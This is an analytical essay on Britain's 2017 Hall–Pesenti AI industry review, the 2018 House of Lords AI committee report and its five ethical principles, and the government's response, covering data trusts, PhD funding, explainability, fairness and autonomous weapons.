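# The Hall–Pesenti review and the House of Lords AI report of 2017–2018

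## The Hall–Pesenti review: a plan to grow the British AI industry

The Hall–Pesenti review is an independent report on the British artificial intelligence (AI) industry. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, a technology executive, wrote it for Theresa May's government, which published it on 15 October 2017. Six months later, a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, published a report that focused much more on ethics. The government had to decide how to respond to both reports.

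May's ministers announced the review in their Digital Strategy of March 2017. In their Industrial Strategy, which they put out for consultation in January 2017 and finalised that November, they named AI and data as one of four "Grand Challenges" for the country. In November they also announced three new bodies: an AI Council of leading figures from industry and academia, an Office for AI within government to support it, and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise ministers. May (2018), in *Theresa May's Davos address in full*, told the World Economic Forum on 25 January that she wanted the Centre to work with other countries on "the safe, ethical and innovative deployment of Artificial Intelligence".

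By then the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had existed for seven months. A select committee is a small group of members whom the House appoints to study a subject, hear witnesses and make recommendations. It cannot make the government act, but by convention ministers reply in a paper called a government response, and the House then holds a debate. This committee had a broader remit than Hall and Pesenti. Its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), gives that remit as "to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in artificial intelligence".

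### The case for growth

Hall was Regius Professor of Computer Science at the University of Southampton. Pesenti ran BenevolentTech, the technology division of BenevolentAI, and by the following April he was vice president of AI at Facebook. In the UK Government's press release for the review, *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017), ministers explained that the business and culture departments wanted the two to report on how AI could "best thrive and grow in the UK". The reviewers consulted businesses, academics and investors. Pesenti described their proposals as "deliberately specific", and most of them name an organisation and give it a task.

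Hall and Pesenti (2017), in *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*, cited a forecast by the consultancy Accenture that AI could add £630 billion to the British economy by 2035. Ministers repeated the figure in their press release without the date or Accenture's name. Six months later they quoted an estimate from a different firm, PwC, of a £200 billion contribution, or 10% of GDP, by 2030. Both firms sell advice on adopting AI. The two forecasts cover different years, so they do not directly contradict each other, but the large gap between them shows how uncertain the estimates were.

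The review's figures on investment are firmer. Across the six countries it compared, AI companies raised £5,666 million in venture funds between 2010 and 2016, of which British companies raised £294 million, or about 5%. Yet Britain did not seem short of new companies. May told her Davos audience that a new AI start-up had appeared in the UK every week for three years. The review did not recommend an investment fund, though the Lords committee later proposed one to help small AI companies grow. Hall and Pesenti concentrated on what AI companies need besides money, chiefly data and trained people, and on finding them customers.

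### The 18 recommendations

The UK Government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) lists all 18 recommendations in four groups: three on data, six on skills, three on research and six on uptake, meaning the use of AI by businesses and public services.

The first data recommendation is the data trust, explained below. The second would require publicly funded researchers to publish their underlying data in machine-readable formats, with clear information about rights. The third concerns text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns across large numbers of documents. Mining involves copying the documents, and since 2014 British copyright law had allowed this without the owner's permission only for non-commercial research. A company that paid to read a journal could therefore still need another licence to mine it. Hall and Pesenti wanted "the right to read" published research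 to include the right to mine it by default, so long as nobody used the results to make a substitute for the original works.

Hall and Pesenti wanted industry to pay for a master's programme in AI, starting with 300 students. They wanted government and universities to create at least 200 additional PhD places and to increase that number every year. Universities would look into one-year conversion degrees for graduates of other subjects and develop online courses. A fellowship scheme named after Alan Turing would recruit researchers from abroad. Employers, universities and government would work together to broaden the range of people who enter the field.

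The evidence suggests that universities were short of places rather than applicants. PhD enrolments had almost doubled between 2013 and 2015 but still stood at just under 400. In a government consultation with AI academics, one institution reported turning down 13 viable candidates for every master's place it had. This was only one institution, and perhaps a famous one, but if the same was true elsewhere, funding more places would produce graduates fairly quickly.

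The review's main research recommendation was to make the Alan Turing Institute, which opened in 2015 as a national centre for data science with five founding universities, the national institute for AI as well. Pesenti explained the choice to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence by saying that Turing's name was among the most recognised in the field and that "you are not going to create a new institute that is Turing II". He also said that people in industry doubted whether the institute was as effective as it should be. David Barber, a fellow at the institute, told the committee that it wanted to do more AI work but could not easily do so with its existing resources. A famous name is a weak reason to give an institute a national role, and the recommendation came with no budget. The other two research proposals were more routine. One was for universities to adopt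 common policies for licensing inventions and forming spin-out companies, and the other was for the institute and the research funders to negotiate jointly for computing capacity.

The recommendations on uptake include export support, a guide for businesses by the trade body techUK and its partners, a programme to prepare the public sector, and a request that the government design its competitive research funds to attract AI projects. They also include the two proposals closest to governance, the AI Council and a framework for explaining AI decisions.

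### How a data trust would work

A machine-learning system learns from examples, but often one organisation holds the examples and another wants to build the system. A hospital may have the scans while a start-up has the engineers. The hospital cannot simply publish the scans, because they are personal, so the two must negotiate what the start-up may do with the data, how it will protect them and what each side gets in return. Their agreement fits only that case, and the next hospital and start-up must negotiate a new one.

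Hall and Pesenti proposed making data-sharing agreements reusable through data trusts. They defined a data trust as "a set of relationships underpinned by a repeatable framework" through which parties share data fairly, safely and in keeping with their legal obligations. Two or more organisations with a common problem would adapt the framework's terms to their case, settling each party's rights and responsibilities towards the data. A data trust in this sense is closer to a well-tested template contract with accompanying procedures than to a trust in English law, in which trustees hold property for someone else's benefit. It need not be a legal entity.

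Pesenti described two phases to the committee. In the first, organisations would try various agreements to find out which could serve as templates. He did not expect a single form to emerge, since "one size definitely does not fit all when you share data". The second phase was far more ambitious. A company would still collect data from visitors to its website, but it would not own the data or keep them in its own organisation. It would place them in a trust, where visitors could see clearly how anyone was going to use their data.

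It is not obvious how the first phase leads to the second. A company that holds valuable data has good reason to join a scheme that makes sharing cheaper and safer, but equally good reason to stay out of one that would end its ownership. The formal recommendation covers only the first phase, and the only parties it includes are organisations that hold data and organisations that want to use them. It leaves out the people whom the data describe, and the Lords committee and the government later disagreed about who should represent them.

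### What the reviewers left out

Hall and Pesenti explicitly excluded robotics from their review. They also excluded ethical and social questions, which they described as "beyond the scope and the expertise of this industry-focused review". For those questions, they pointed to the data governance principles that the Royal Society and the British Academy, the national academies for science and for the humanities and social sciences, had published earlier in 2017.

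This was a reasonable choice. Two people, one of them the head of an AI business, had about seven months and a commission to help the sector expand. A code of ethics from them would probably have carried little weight with anyone who already distrusted the sector. But they believed that AI in Britain would "need to build trust and confidence", so they still addressed parts of the subject as a condition of growth.

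The clearest case is Hall and Pesenti's recommendation that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, work with the Turing Institute on a framework for explaining processes, services and decisions delivered by AI, "to improve transparency ...". They put this under uptake, next to export support. On that reasoning, a bank should be able to explain why its system refused a loan, because otherwise customers will distrust such systems and the bank will be slower to use them. Someone concerned with the customer's rights may well ask for the same framework, but would have no reason to drop it if it slowed adoption.

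Hall and Pesenti wanted the AI Council to coordinate the sector and help it grow. Pesenti told the committee that it should not be too big and should mix industry, academia and government, with one or two representatives each from large companies and from start-ups. It would report every year on the country's progress against agreed measures. Foreign companies with an interest in the UK could have seats. Hall and Pesenti also wrote that the council should not be ultimately responsible for governance and oversight, because its members would have conflicts of interest.

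That left no body responsible for oversight, and the review did not propose one. A few weeks later, ministers announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in the November Budget to fill that role. The academies had a better claim to the idea than Hall and Pesenti, because they had called for a body to steward the use of data. The Royal Society's *Prime Minister speech on national centre for ethical oversight of AI* (2018) presented the Centre as reflecting that call.

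A commentator in BBC News' *UK PM seeks 'safe and ethical' artificial intelligence* questioned the need for the Centre, pointing out that the Turing Institute already had a similar mission, and reported a worry that China would press ahead with the technology while Britain agonised over it. Matt Hancock, the minister for digital policy, told the Lords committee that he did not want the institute to do the thinking on ethics as well, because he wanted it to be free to take industrial sponsorship and work directly for companies. Hall and Pesenti had reasoned in the same way about the AI Council. The worry about China is harder to assess, since the Centre was to be an advisory body with no power to delay anyone's work.

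### What the government took up

In the same November Budget, the chancellor set aside over £75 million for the review's main recommendations, including new fellowships, 450 PhD researchers and exploratory work on data trusts, according to the law firm Ashfords' *Autumn Budget 2017* (2017). The UK Government responded more fully in its *AI Sector Deal* of 26 April 2018, a package of commitments by government, industry and universities. Hall and Pesenti signed its foreword with the two responsible ministers. The deal came out ten days after the Lords report, too soon to be a reply to it.

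The deal was worth up to £0.95 billion, of which up to £603 million was newly allocated and up to £342 million came from existing budgets. The total excluded a further £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles. The newly allocated money seems to have included private investment. In its press release on the deal, the UK Government (2018) counted almost £300 million of private investment and more than £300 million of new government funding for research, which together come to roughly £603 million. If those are the same sums, new public money made up about a third of the headline figure. Some of the spending also had little to do with the review. Ministers listed £93 million for robotics and AI in extreme environments such as nuclear sites and deep mines, with £69 million more from industry, although Hall and Pesenti had not covered robotics.

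| What the review asked for | What the Sector Deal promised |
|---|---|
| Industry-funded master's programme, first cohort of 300 | Industry-funded master's programme with an internship, first cohort of 200 a year |
| At least 200 additional PhD places, growing each year | 450 new PhD places; 200 additional studentships a year by 2020–21; at least 1,000 government-supported places at any one time by 2025 |
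| Turing AI Fellowships | A first cohort of 10 fellows |
| A programme to develop data trusts | Work with industry to explore data trusts and similar frameworks |
| A framework for explaining AI decisions | Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office and the Turing Institute |
| An AI Council | An AI Council, with the Office for AI to support it |

The planned first intake of the master's programme shrank by a third, to 200 places. Industry was to pay for the programme, so ministers could not guarantee that number, and the UK Government called it a target in a statement on the deal.

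The government met the request for more doctorates, but it announced them more than once, which makes it appear to have gone well beyond what was asked. The 450 places were not new in April, since the chancellor had already funded 450 in November. In between, Theresa May had said at Davos that the government was spending £45 million on additional PhDs in AI and related subjects. These are probably the same places again, since £45 million would give each of 450 students £100,000, a plausible price for a funded doctorate. The press release on the deal referred to "1,000 new government funded AI PhDs", but in the deal itself the government promised 1,000 places in existence at any one time by 2025. With 200 additional students a year, each taking about four years, there would be some 800 at once. Reaching 1,000 would require either counting existing places or increasing the intake over time,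 as Hall and Pesenti had asked.

They wrote that the deal "delivers on the recommendations" of the review. By a generous count, 15 of the 18 recommendations have some counterpart in the deal. The other three are the right to mine published research, common university policies on spin-outs, and online courses. None of these would have cost the Treasury much, but the first meant changing copyright law, probably against publishers' wishes, and universities would have had to carry out the other two.

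## The Lords committee's case for ethical AI and its five principles

The House of Lords asked its committee to examine the ethical and social questions that Hall and Pesenti left out. It appointed 13 members on 29 June 2017, while Hall and Pesenti were still working on their review. The members came from several parties and included the sociologist Lord Giddens, the film producer Lord Puttnam and the Bishop of Oxford. The chairman, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, was also a partner in the law firm DLA Piper. Several other members declared business interests. Lord Levene, for example, chaired the British arm of the defence company General Dynamics. Clement-Jones told the House in November 2018 that the members had worked intensively for nine months and reached "a high degree of unanimity" (Hansard, 2018).

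The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence reported receiving 223 pieces of written evidence and questioning 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017. Its appendix of witnesses matches the figures for witnesses and sessions, but the reference numbers on the written submissions run to at least 248, perhaps because they include late and supplementary papers. The witnesses were academics, ministers, regulators, journalists and campaigners, with about a dozen people from technology companies and investment firms. Members also visited DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and took a lesson in programming a neural network.

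### The risks the committee took seriously

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about machines far more intelligent than people, gave evidence in the first session, alongside Hall and the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. The committee discussed such machines but concluded that the real opportunities and risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It was concerned about prejudiced or unexplained decisions, control of data by a few companies, lost jobs, forged recordings and automated fraud.

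The members limited almost all of their report to narrow AI, meaning systems that perform particular tasks. They wrote that there had been "little to no progress" towards a machine with the full range of human abilities, citing only Wooldridge's written evidence. Other witnesses complained that films and newspapers were drawing attention away from immediate dangers and towards remote ones. Some of these witnesses were AI researchers who had their own reasons to want calmer coverage, because they feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

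This was weak support for setting aside a whole class of risk. The claim about progress described AI fairly in 2018, but it was out of date within a few years, and a lack of progress so far was never strong evidence about future progress. None of the committee's five principles deals directly with a system too capable for its makers to control.

### Why Britain should specialise in ethics

The committee's argument about Britain's place in the world has five premises:

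1. Britain cannot match American or Chinese spending on AI.
2. Vague talk of "leading" in AI is therefore unrealistic and unhelpful.
3. Other countries have chosen specialities that suit their strengths.
4. There is a demand for shared ethical principles, and neither the United States nor China is likely to meet it.
5. Britain has the universities, law firms, financial companies and diplomatic experience to do so.

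The members concluded that Britain should become "a pioneer in ethical AI".

The evidence for the spending gap is good. The chipmaker Nvidia told the committee that the government of one Chinese city, Tianjin, had announced a $5 billion investment in AI, and it put research spending by Baidu and Google at $20–30 billion. The whole AI Sector Deal was worth less than £1 billion. According to Microsoft, China and India each produced 300,000 computer science graduates in a year when Britain produced 7,000. Technology companies have an interest in higher government spending on research and education, but the gap is too large for that interest to matter much. Even Pesenti told the committee that Britain "is not going to be the best at everything in AI", though he still saw an important role for the country if it was "nimble, clever and move[d] quickly".

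The members supported the premise about specialities with oral evidence from the heads of two research institutes abroad. Alan Bernstein described Canada's effort to attract researchers back from the United States, and Wolfgang Wahlster described Germany's focus on AI for manufacturing. The governments of Japan and South Korea wrote about areas such as robotics and consumer goods. These examples make a reasonable case for choosing a speciality, but none of these countries had chosen ethics. German manufacturers will buy AI that improves their factories, but it is much less clear who would pay for a British speciality in ethics.

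The committee mostly asserted the other two premises. It cited no evidence for its view that the American administration seemed "relatively uninterested in AI", or that the dominance of a few companies made a democratic debate there unlikely. Its list of British strengths, which includes the BBC and the country's humanities departments, is plausible but equally unsupported. It had more evidence about China. Several witnesses, including the online grocer Ocado, said that China's loose limits on the use of data gave it a competitive advantage. That makes Chinese leadership on ethics less likely, but it also suggests that ethical limits can put a country at a competitive disadvantage. Ocado warned Britain not to over-regulate.

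The largest gap in the committee's case is that ruling out the United States and China didn't leave Britain as the only candidate to lead on ethical AI, because the European Union plainly wanted that role too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was to take effect in May 2018, and the European Parliament had already called for common rules on robotics and AI. The committee knew this, and many witnesses wanted Britain to keep working with the EU after Brexit, which would probably have made Britain one contributor among many.

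Even without a rival, Britain would have needed other countries to follow it. The committee admitted that Britain's decisions would be "for naught" if the rest of the world went in a different direction, so it also proposed a global summit.

UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) presented ethics as the best way to secure AI's benefits for the economy, and quoted Clement-Jones on a "unique opportunity" to lead internationally. May had made a similar pitch at Davos three months earlier. Hall and Pesenti had treated trust as a condition for selling AI, and the committee differed from them mainly in treating ethics as something Britain could be known for.

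### Why the committee rejected a general AI law

The committee sorted its witnesses into three camps on whether AI needed new legislation. One camp thought existing law was sufficient. TechUK, which represented over 950 companies, said that concerns about AI centred on the use of data, which data protection law already covered. Bradley Love, a fellow of the Turing Institute, pointed out that Britain also had laws on faulty products and on the release of harmful code such as viruses.

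Others wanted immediate action. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics argued that delay would perpetuate injustice, since nobody could guarantee that algorithms were unbiased. The law firm Bristows thought regulation could even speed up adoption, citing aviation, where robust rules help people trust an inherently risky activity. The cautious camp wanted to go in stages. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, recommended that government first encourage ethical frameworks and self-regulation, and intervene based on principles and careful study, without waiting for something to go wrong.

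The members ended up close to the cautious camp. They wrote that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate." Chris Reed, a professor of electronic commerce law, had told them that no single regime could suit every kind of AI. Jerry Fishenden, an expert on digital government, predicted that companies would escape an AI law by no longer calling their products AI. His objection is strong, because the committee's witnesses had defined the term in dozens of different ways. The members also noted that few witnesses had a clear idea of what specific regulation to consider.

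Privacy campaigners also disagreed about who should enforce the rules. Big Brother Watch wanted a new body to scrutinise algorithms. Javier Ruiz Diaz of the Open Rights Group feared a new regulator would overlap with many others and preferred to make the existing ones better informed about AI. The committee agreed with him. A health regulator would deal with AI in medicine and a financial regulator with AI in banking, while the Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would look for gaps between them. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, had told the committee that preparing for the new data protection rules felt "a little like changing a tyre on a moving car". The committee also wanted the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, to advise on whether regulators had enough money.

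The plan's weak point was its heavy reliance on data protection law. The committee welcomed the GDPR and the accompanying British bill because they appeared to address many witnesses' concerns about personal data. But earlier in its report, it had worried that the bill's safeguards on automated decisions covered only significant decisions based "solely on automated processing". Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, had explained that few highly significant decisions fit that description. Software that helps detect child abuse, for instance, usually advises a person who then decides, so those decisions would fall outside the safeguards.

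### The five principles

In place of a law, the committee suggested five principles as the starting point for a voluntary AI Code:

1. People should develop AI "for the common good and benefit of humanity".
2. AI should "operate on principles of intelligibility and fairness".
3. Nobody should use AI to "diminish the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities".
4. Every citizen has a right to an education that enables them to "flourish mentally, emotionally and economically alongside artificial intelligence".
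5. Nobody should ever give AI "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

The members defined none of the main terms in the principles themselves. Broad wording may have made it easier for 13 people from different parties to agree, but it would have left much of the work of defining those terms to whoever drafted the code.

The principle of **the common good** draws on evidence about who gains from AI. The Charities Aid Foundation warned that AI could concentrate wealth and power among the few people who own it. Olly Buston, who ran the think tank Future Advocacy, expected most of London to do well while parts of the Midlands and northern England suffered most. The committee called the risk of greater inequality "very real". But the principle's wording gives no way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. If a retailer replaces its warehouse staff with machines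 and cuts its prices, customers benefit but workers are harmed, and both the retailer and the union could appeal to the common good.

**Intelligibility and fairness.** The committee used "intelligibility" to mean either technical transparency, which lets experts see how a system works, or explainability, which gives people reasons for its decisions. Witnesses had told it that even developers of deep learning systems, which pass data through many layers of calculation, cannot always tell which factors led to a result. The committee recognised that the owner of a self-driving car and a crash investigator need very different explanations, but the principle does not indicate how much explanation either should get.

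On fairness, the committee heard about COMPAS, a system that several American states use to rate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Will Crosthwait, the co-founder of an AI start-up, cited investigations which found that it commonly overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. A commitment to fairness alone would not settle such a case. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in group B. A system marks 50 people in group A as high risk and is right about 40 of them. In group B it marks 20 and is right about 16. In both groups, 80% of its high-risk ratings are correct, and it identifies 80% of the people who will reoffend. But among people who will not reoffend, it wrongly marks 20% in group A (10 out of 50) and 5% in group B (4 out of 80). Its maker could call it fair because its ratings are equally reliable for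 both groups, but people in group A who will not reoffend could reasonably disagree, because they are four times as likely to be wrongly marked as their counterparts in group B.

**Data rights and privacy.** The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind the personal data of around 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting acute kidney injury. The Information Commissioner's Office ruled that the trust had failed to comply with data protection law. This is the obvious case for the principle to cover, but it would not have applied because, as the committee acknowledged, the app did not use AI. It is also unclear how the principle would protect families and communities, since the law protects data about individuals and the committee did not explain what rights a family would have or who would exercise them. Olivier Thereaux of the Open Data Institute had told the committee that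 data can concern more than one person. The record of a phone call, for example, concerns both callers, so neither can easily claim it as their own.

**Education.** This principle seems out of place in a code for organisations that develop or use AI. The findings behind it are mostly about schools. Miles Berry, who helped design the computing curriculum that England introduced in 2014, said the draft he and his colleagues gave to ministers went "much further" on the morality of technology than the final version. The Royal Society had found that the government met only 68% of its target for recruiting trainee computing teachers between 2012 and 2017. These are serious problems for the government to solve. A company that signs a code can train its own staff, but it cannot educate "all citizens", and the principle does not specify who must.

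**The power to hurt, destroy or deceive.** This principle is the most specific of the five and the only absolute ban. It draws on evidence about weapons and manipulation. Alvin Wilby of the defence company Thales considered the Harpy, an Israeli drone, to be an autonomous weapon, describing it as "capable of loitering over an area and deciding which target to go for". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, thought it was a relatively simple computational system and an example of the arms industry using the term AI far too freely.

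Whether the Harpy would break the ban depends on definitions that the committee left out of it:

- On the American definition, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The Harpy appears to qualify.
- The British Ministry of Defence required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". The Harpy does not come close.
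- If Sharkey was right that it is hardly AI at all, the ban does not apply.
- Its makers designed it to attack radar, so they could also argue that it destroys equipment and not human beings, although a radar may well have a crew.

The American Patriot missile system is a harder case still, because it makes an automated decision that a person has a brief period to veto. The crew can formally veto the decision, but it is doubtful that they hold that power in practice if they have only seconds to judge it. The committee asked the government to bring its definition closer to those of other countries, but a signatory to the code would have had no definition to work from.

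The word "deceive" causes a different problem. Witnesses worried about forged video and political messages tailored to each voter. In those cases a person decides to mislead the public and uses AI as a tool, so the AI arguably has no autonomous power to deceive. Yet the Lords report opens with an imagined day in which someone phones their bank and talks to "Sarah", which turns out to be software. The caller is "a little unnerved" but does not mind, because the software got the job done. Read strictly, the principle could therefore allow the forged video but prohibit the bank's software.

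### How the AI Code would work

Companies were already writing their own principles. IBM announced three in January 2017, and the accounting software company Sage announced five that June. Kriti Sharma, a vice president at Sage, had taken its principles to 1,500 AI developers in London, but told the committee that "this will not work if it is just Sage, SAP or IBM". She wanted the government to help the industry agree on a common checklist.

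The committee gave that job to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, with help from the AI Council and the Turing Institute. Public bodies and companies that develop or use AI would sign up voluntarily to the code, which would vary by sector where necessary. It would contain guidance for whole organisations, questions and checklists for the people who design and operate systems, and concrete examples. Signatories would also have to show that they had considered setting up an ethics board, but they would not have to set one up. An outside body, perhaps the Centre itself, would monitor and advise them, and in extreme cases could withdraw its seal of approval.

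Losing the seal would hurt a company only if its customers knew and cared about it. AdChoices, the advertising industry's voluntary scheme for telling people when an advert targets them, was a discouraging precedent, and the committee called it "largely ineffective". The committee also warned the government not to turn the Centre into a regulator by accident, but a body that checks whether companies follow a code and penalises those that do not is already almost a regulator.

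Mike Lynch, a technology entrepreneur, told the committee that voluntary measures could not work because "there is no agreement and precedent for what is and is not acceptable", and different people would answer the open questions differently. He believed that only law and regulation would work. Eileen Burbidge, a partner at the investment firm Passion Capital, argued that companies would behave well out of self-interest, because those that could show that they had ethics boards and reviewed their policies would attract customers and partners more readily.

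Burbidge's argument works best where the people at risk are also the customers. A patient might avoid an app with a bad reputation, but a defendant cannot choose which system a court uses to rate him, and a job applicant usually cannot choose how an employer screens applications. The court or employer buying the system may care more about price or accuracy than about ethics.

Lynch seems to have been right that the rules lacked agreed meanings, as the trouble with "fairness" and "deceive" shows. But legislators would have faced the same disagreements. The advantage of law is that courts and regulators decide actual cases, and their decisions gradually settle what the words mean. An oversight body could do some of that for a voluntary code if it published its rulings with reasons, but the committee did not ask it to do so.

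The committee members asked Timothy Lanfear of Nvidia how the company made sure that its staff knew and followed its ethical principles. He struggled to answer because, he said, "as a technologist it is not my core thinking". The members doubted that he was alone in this and wrote that mechanisms must be found to stop such principles from becoming a "meaningless box-ticking exercise". A checklist meant to prevent this could become a box-ticking exercise itself, but one inspected by someone outside the company is better than one that nobody inspects.

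The government had also been slow to develop ethical guidance for its own staff. In May 2016 Hancock had announced a Data Science Ethical Framework for consultation, with six principles for data scientists in the public sector, such as starting with a clear user need and intruding on privacy as little as possible. Fishenden welcomed the draft, but by July 2017 he could find no sign of a consultation or of any improvements, and wrote that the execution "lacks credibility". Officials did not announce that they were updating it until that November. This guidance should have been much easier to establish than a code for every organisation using AI. The committee cited the delay as a reason to doubt that ministers' new Digital Charter, a programme to agree norms for the online world, would produce the code it wanted.

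The committee therefore asked for the code "with a degree of urgency", and said it could in time provide the basis for legislation, if necessary. It did not set a date for reviewing the voluntary code or say what kind of failure would show that a law was needed.

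## The government's response: what it accepted, refused and left unanswered

The government replied to the Lords report on 28 June 2018, in a paper from the business department, the digital department and the Office for AI. Ministers reprinted the committee's 74 numbered conclusions and recommendations and answered them in groups. The Labour peer Lord Stevenson had already complained on 26 April, when the government presented the AI Sector Deal, that neither the statement nor its accompanying papers mentioned the Lords report (Hansard, 2018).

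### The missing principles

The five principles do not appear in the response, partly because the committee left them out of the numbered list of formal conclusions at the end of its report. It also left out the proposal for an outside body to oversee companies that signed the AI Code. In items 73 and 74 the committee asked for a code, but said little about its content except that organisations should have considered setting up ethics boards. Ministers could therefore answer all 74 items without taking a position on whether, for example, AI should ever have the power to deceive people. But they can hardly have overlooked the principles, which the committee also mentioned in its opening summary.

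Ministers were vague about the code itself. The UK Government wrote in its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) that "high level themes" were emerging in the ethics of AI, that the committee had drawn attention to some of them, and that many were "not inherently new or unique". The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would consult the public that summer and then choose its projects, but ministers did not say whether a code would be one of them.

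The government repeated this answer almost word for word at the end of the paper, beneath a list of nine recommendations that involved the Centre. It acknowledged that it had answered these only in part or omitted them, explained that it was still setting up the Centre, and promised that the committee's ideas would make "an invaluable contribution" to the Centre's first work programme.

Ministers neither adopted nor rejected the proposal. They did not tell the Centre to draft a code or set a deadline for one, although the committee had asked for urgency. They also did not say that Britain had no need for a shared code, or that companies should write their own. Elsewhere in the paper they clearly accepted some proposals and rejected others, so they were probably being vague here on purpose.

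The government had a fair reason not to give the Centre the committee's code before the consultation, because an advisory body has little independence if ministers settle its agenda before it has consulted anyone. But the government did not apply that reasoning consistently. In the same paper, it gave the Centre a task from the industry review, writing that a "core function" would be to help design data-sharing frameworks, including the data trusts that Hall and Pesenti had proposed.

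### How far the two sides agreed

The ministers for science and for digital industries presented the response as broadly agreeing with the Committee. In their covering letter to Lord Clement-Jones, Gyimah and James (2018) wrote that they were "reassured that the Committee's findings and recommendations align to the Government's work". They were also "sympathetic to the ambition of the report", but said their focus was "on policy development at this stage". The trade press seems to have accepted this account. Computer Weekly's *Government welcomes Lords AI report, vaunts industrial strategy* (2018) described the response as supportive.

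The letter was accurate about legislation. The committee had concluded that a blanket AI law would be inappropriate at this stage and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors. Ministers wrote that the government "agrees with the recommendation". They promised a ministerial working group to look for areas where regulation needed to adapt, and a £10 million fund to help regulators develop new approaches to emerging technologies.

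The government and the committee agreed less about what regulators would need. Ministers did not mention the committee's request for the National Audit Office to advise on regulators' funding, and pointed instead to the £10 million fund and the Centre's £9 million budget. The fund was meant to support new approaches that "enable" technologies such as AI, which is different from paying for staff to investigate complaints.

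### Explaining a diagnosis

The committee thought it "not acceptable" to deploy an AI system that could have a substantial impact on a person's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. Users might have to delay using deep learning systems for particular purposes if the systems could not do this. Some witnesses had objected that human decisions can be just as hard to understand, and others that using only fully understood techniques would limit what AI could achieve. The committee still wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems in safety-critical fields, even if they were less accurate.

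The Department of Health and Social Care objected that this rule was too broad. Many of the most important medical uses of AI, including diagnosis, would rely on deep learning, and the department feared that too much emphasis on transparency could deny patients "an important component of their care".

In breast screening, two people normally read each woman's images, and the Royal College of Radiologists had told the committee that AI could replace one of them. The service screens about two million women a year. If a reader gets through 55 sets of images an hour, replacing one of the two readers would free roughly 36,000 hours of specialists' time a year.

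Suppose the human reader sees nothing wrong in a woman's images, but the system recommends calling her back. The recall could lead to early treatment or an unnecessary biopsy, so it may affect her life substantially. The system has learned from many past images and cannot explain its recommendation as a radiologist could. Under the committee's rule, the hospital should not be using it yet.

The department preferred to "mitigate or bypass" the problem with two techniques:

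- **Counterfactuals** describe what would have had to be different for the result to change. Without a certain cluster of white specks, for example, the system would not have recalled this patient.
- **Weightings** show how much each input contributed to the result. The specks may have counted heavily and the patient's age only slightly.

Either technique would help the radiologist look again in the right place, but neither would fully explain why the system treats such specks as a sign of cancer, or establish that it is right to do so. The committee did not define "full and satisfactory", so it is unclear whether it would have accepted these techniques. If it would have, there was no real disagreement about this case. If not, the delay could leave cancers undetected. A system that found just one additional cancer in every 10,000 women would find 200 a year across the whole service.

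The department seems to have had the better argument on screening, though it left out the best reason for it. Doctors usually find out later whether a patient had cancer, so researchers can measure how often a system is right, and for which groups of women, without understanding how it works. Academics at the University of Edinburgh had made a similar suggestion to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, proposing that critical systems be licensed if they pass standardised tests "irrespective of the mechanism" inside them.

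Testing works less well for many other decisions. A bank that refuses someone a loan never learns whether that person would have repaid it, so it is harder to show that the refusal was a mistake, and the reasons for it matter more. Yet ministers applied their objection beyond medicine, writing that overemphasis on transparency could deter the development of AI in general.

Ministers were also reluctant to require companies to disclose that they were using AI at all, although a loan applicant who does not know that software was involved is unlikely to ask how it reached its decision. The committee wanted industry to agree on a voluntary way of telling consumers when AI was making significant or sensitive decisions. Ministers promised to raise this with the AI Council, but would leave it to individual businesses for the time being.

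### The definition of an autonomous weapon

The committee compared Britain's definition of an autonomous system with eight definitions of autonomous weapons from abroad. The foreign definitions all depended on how much control people had over the weapon. The British one required the system to understand intent, which the committee thought could imply some degree of sentience. Noel Sharkey, the Sheffield roboticist, told the committee that this set the bar so high that the definition was effectively meaningless.

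The wording mattered because the Ministry of Defence had said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Under such a demanding definition, it could keep that promise while building weapons that most other countries would call autonomous. BAE Systems already called its Taranis unmanned aircraft autonomous. The campaign group Article 36 warned in *Lords AI committee* that Britain could end up with weapons that chose and attacked targets without acceptable human control but fell outside its definition.

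The committee wanted a panel of military and AI experts to agree on a new definition within eight months. The ministry replied that it had "no plans to change the definition". It pointed out that a group of government experts meeting under the United Nations convention on certain conventional weapons had not yet agreed on one. It made the same argument in a separate written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*.

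There was no single international definition for Britain to adopt. France's definition covered only weapons with no human supervision, while Austria's included those with "a lesser degree" of human control than traditional arms. But Britain could have based its own definition on human control without choosing between them. The ministry's reply also did not address the committee's main complaint that the British definition was itself making international agreement harder, a problem that waiting for other countries to agree would not solve.

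### Who speaks for the people in the data

Hall and Pesenti had designed data trusts around the organisations that hold data and those that want to use it. The committee objected that people whose personal data went into a trust would have no way to "make their views heard, or shape the decisions of these trusts". It suggested regular consultation, personal data representatives or some other means of giving them a voice.

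Its account of the original idea was muddled. In one paragraph it said Hall and Pesenti had proposed trusts that individuals could choose to join and help govern, and in the next it criticised the proposal for giving individuals no say. The second description matches what Hall and Pesenti had formally recommended.

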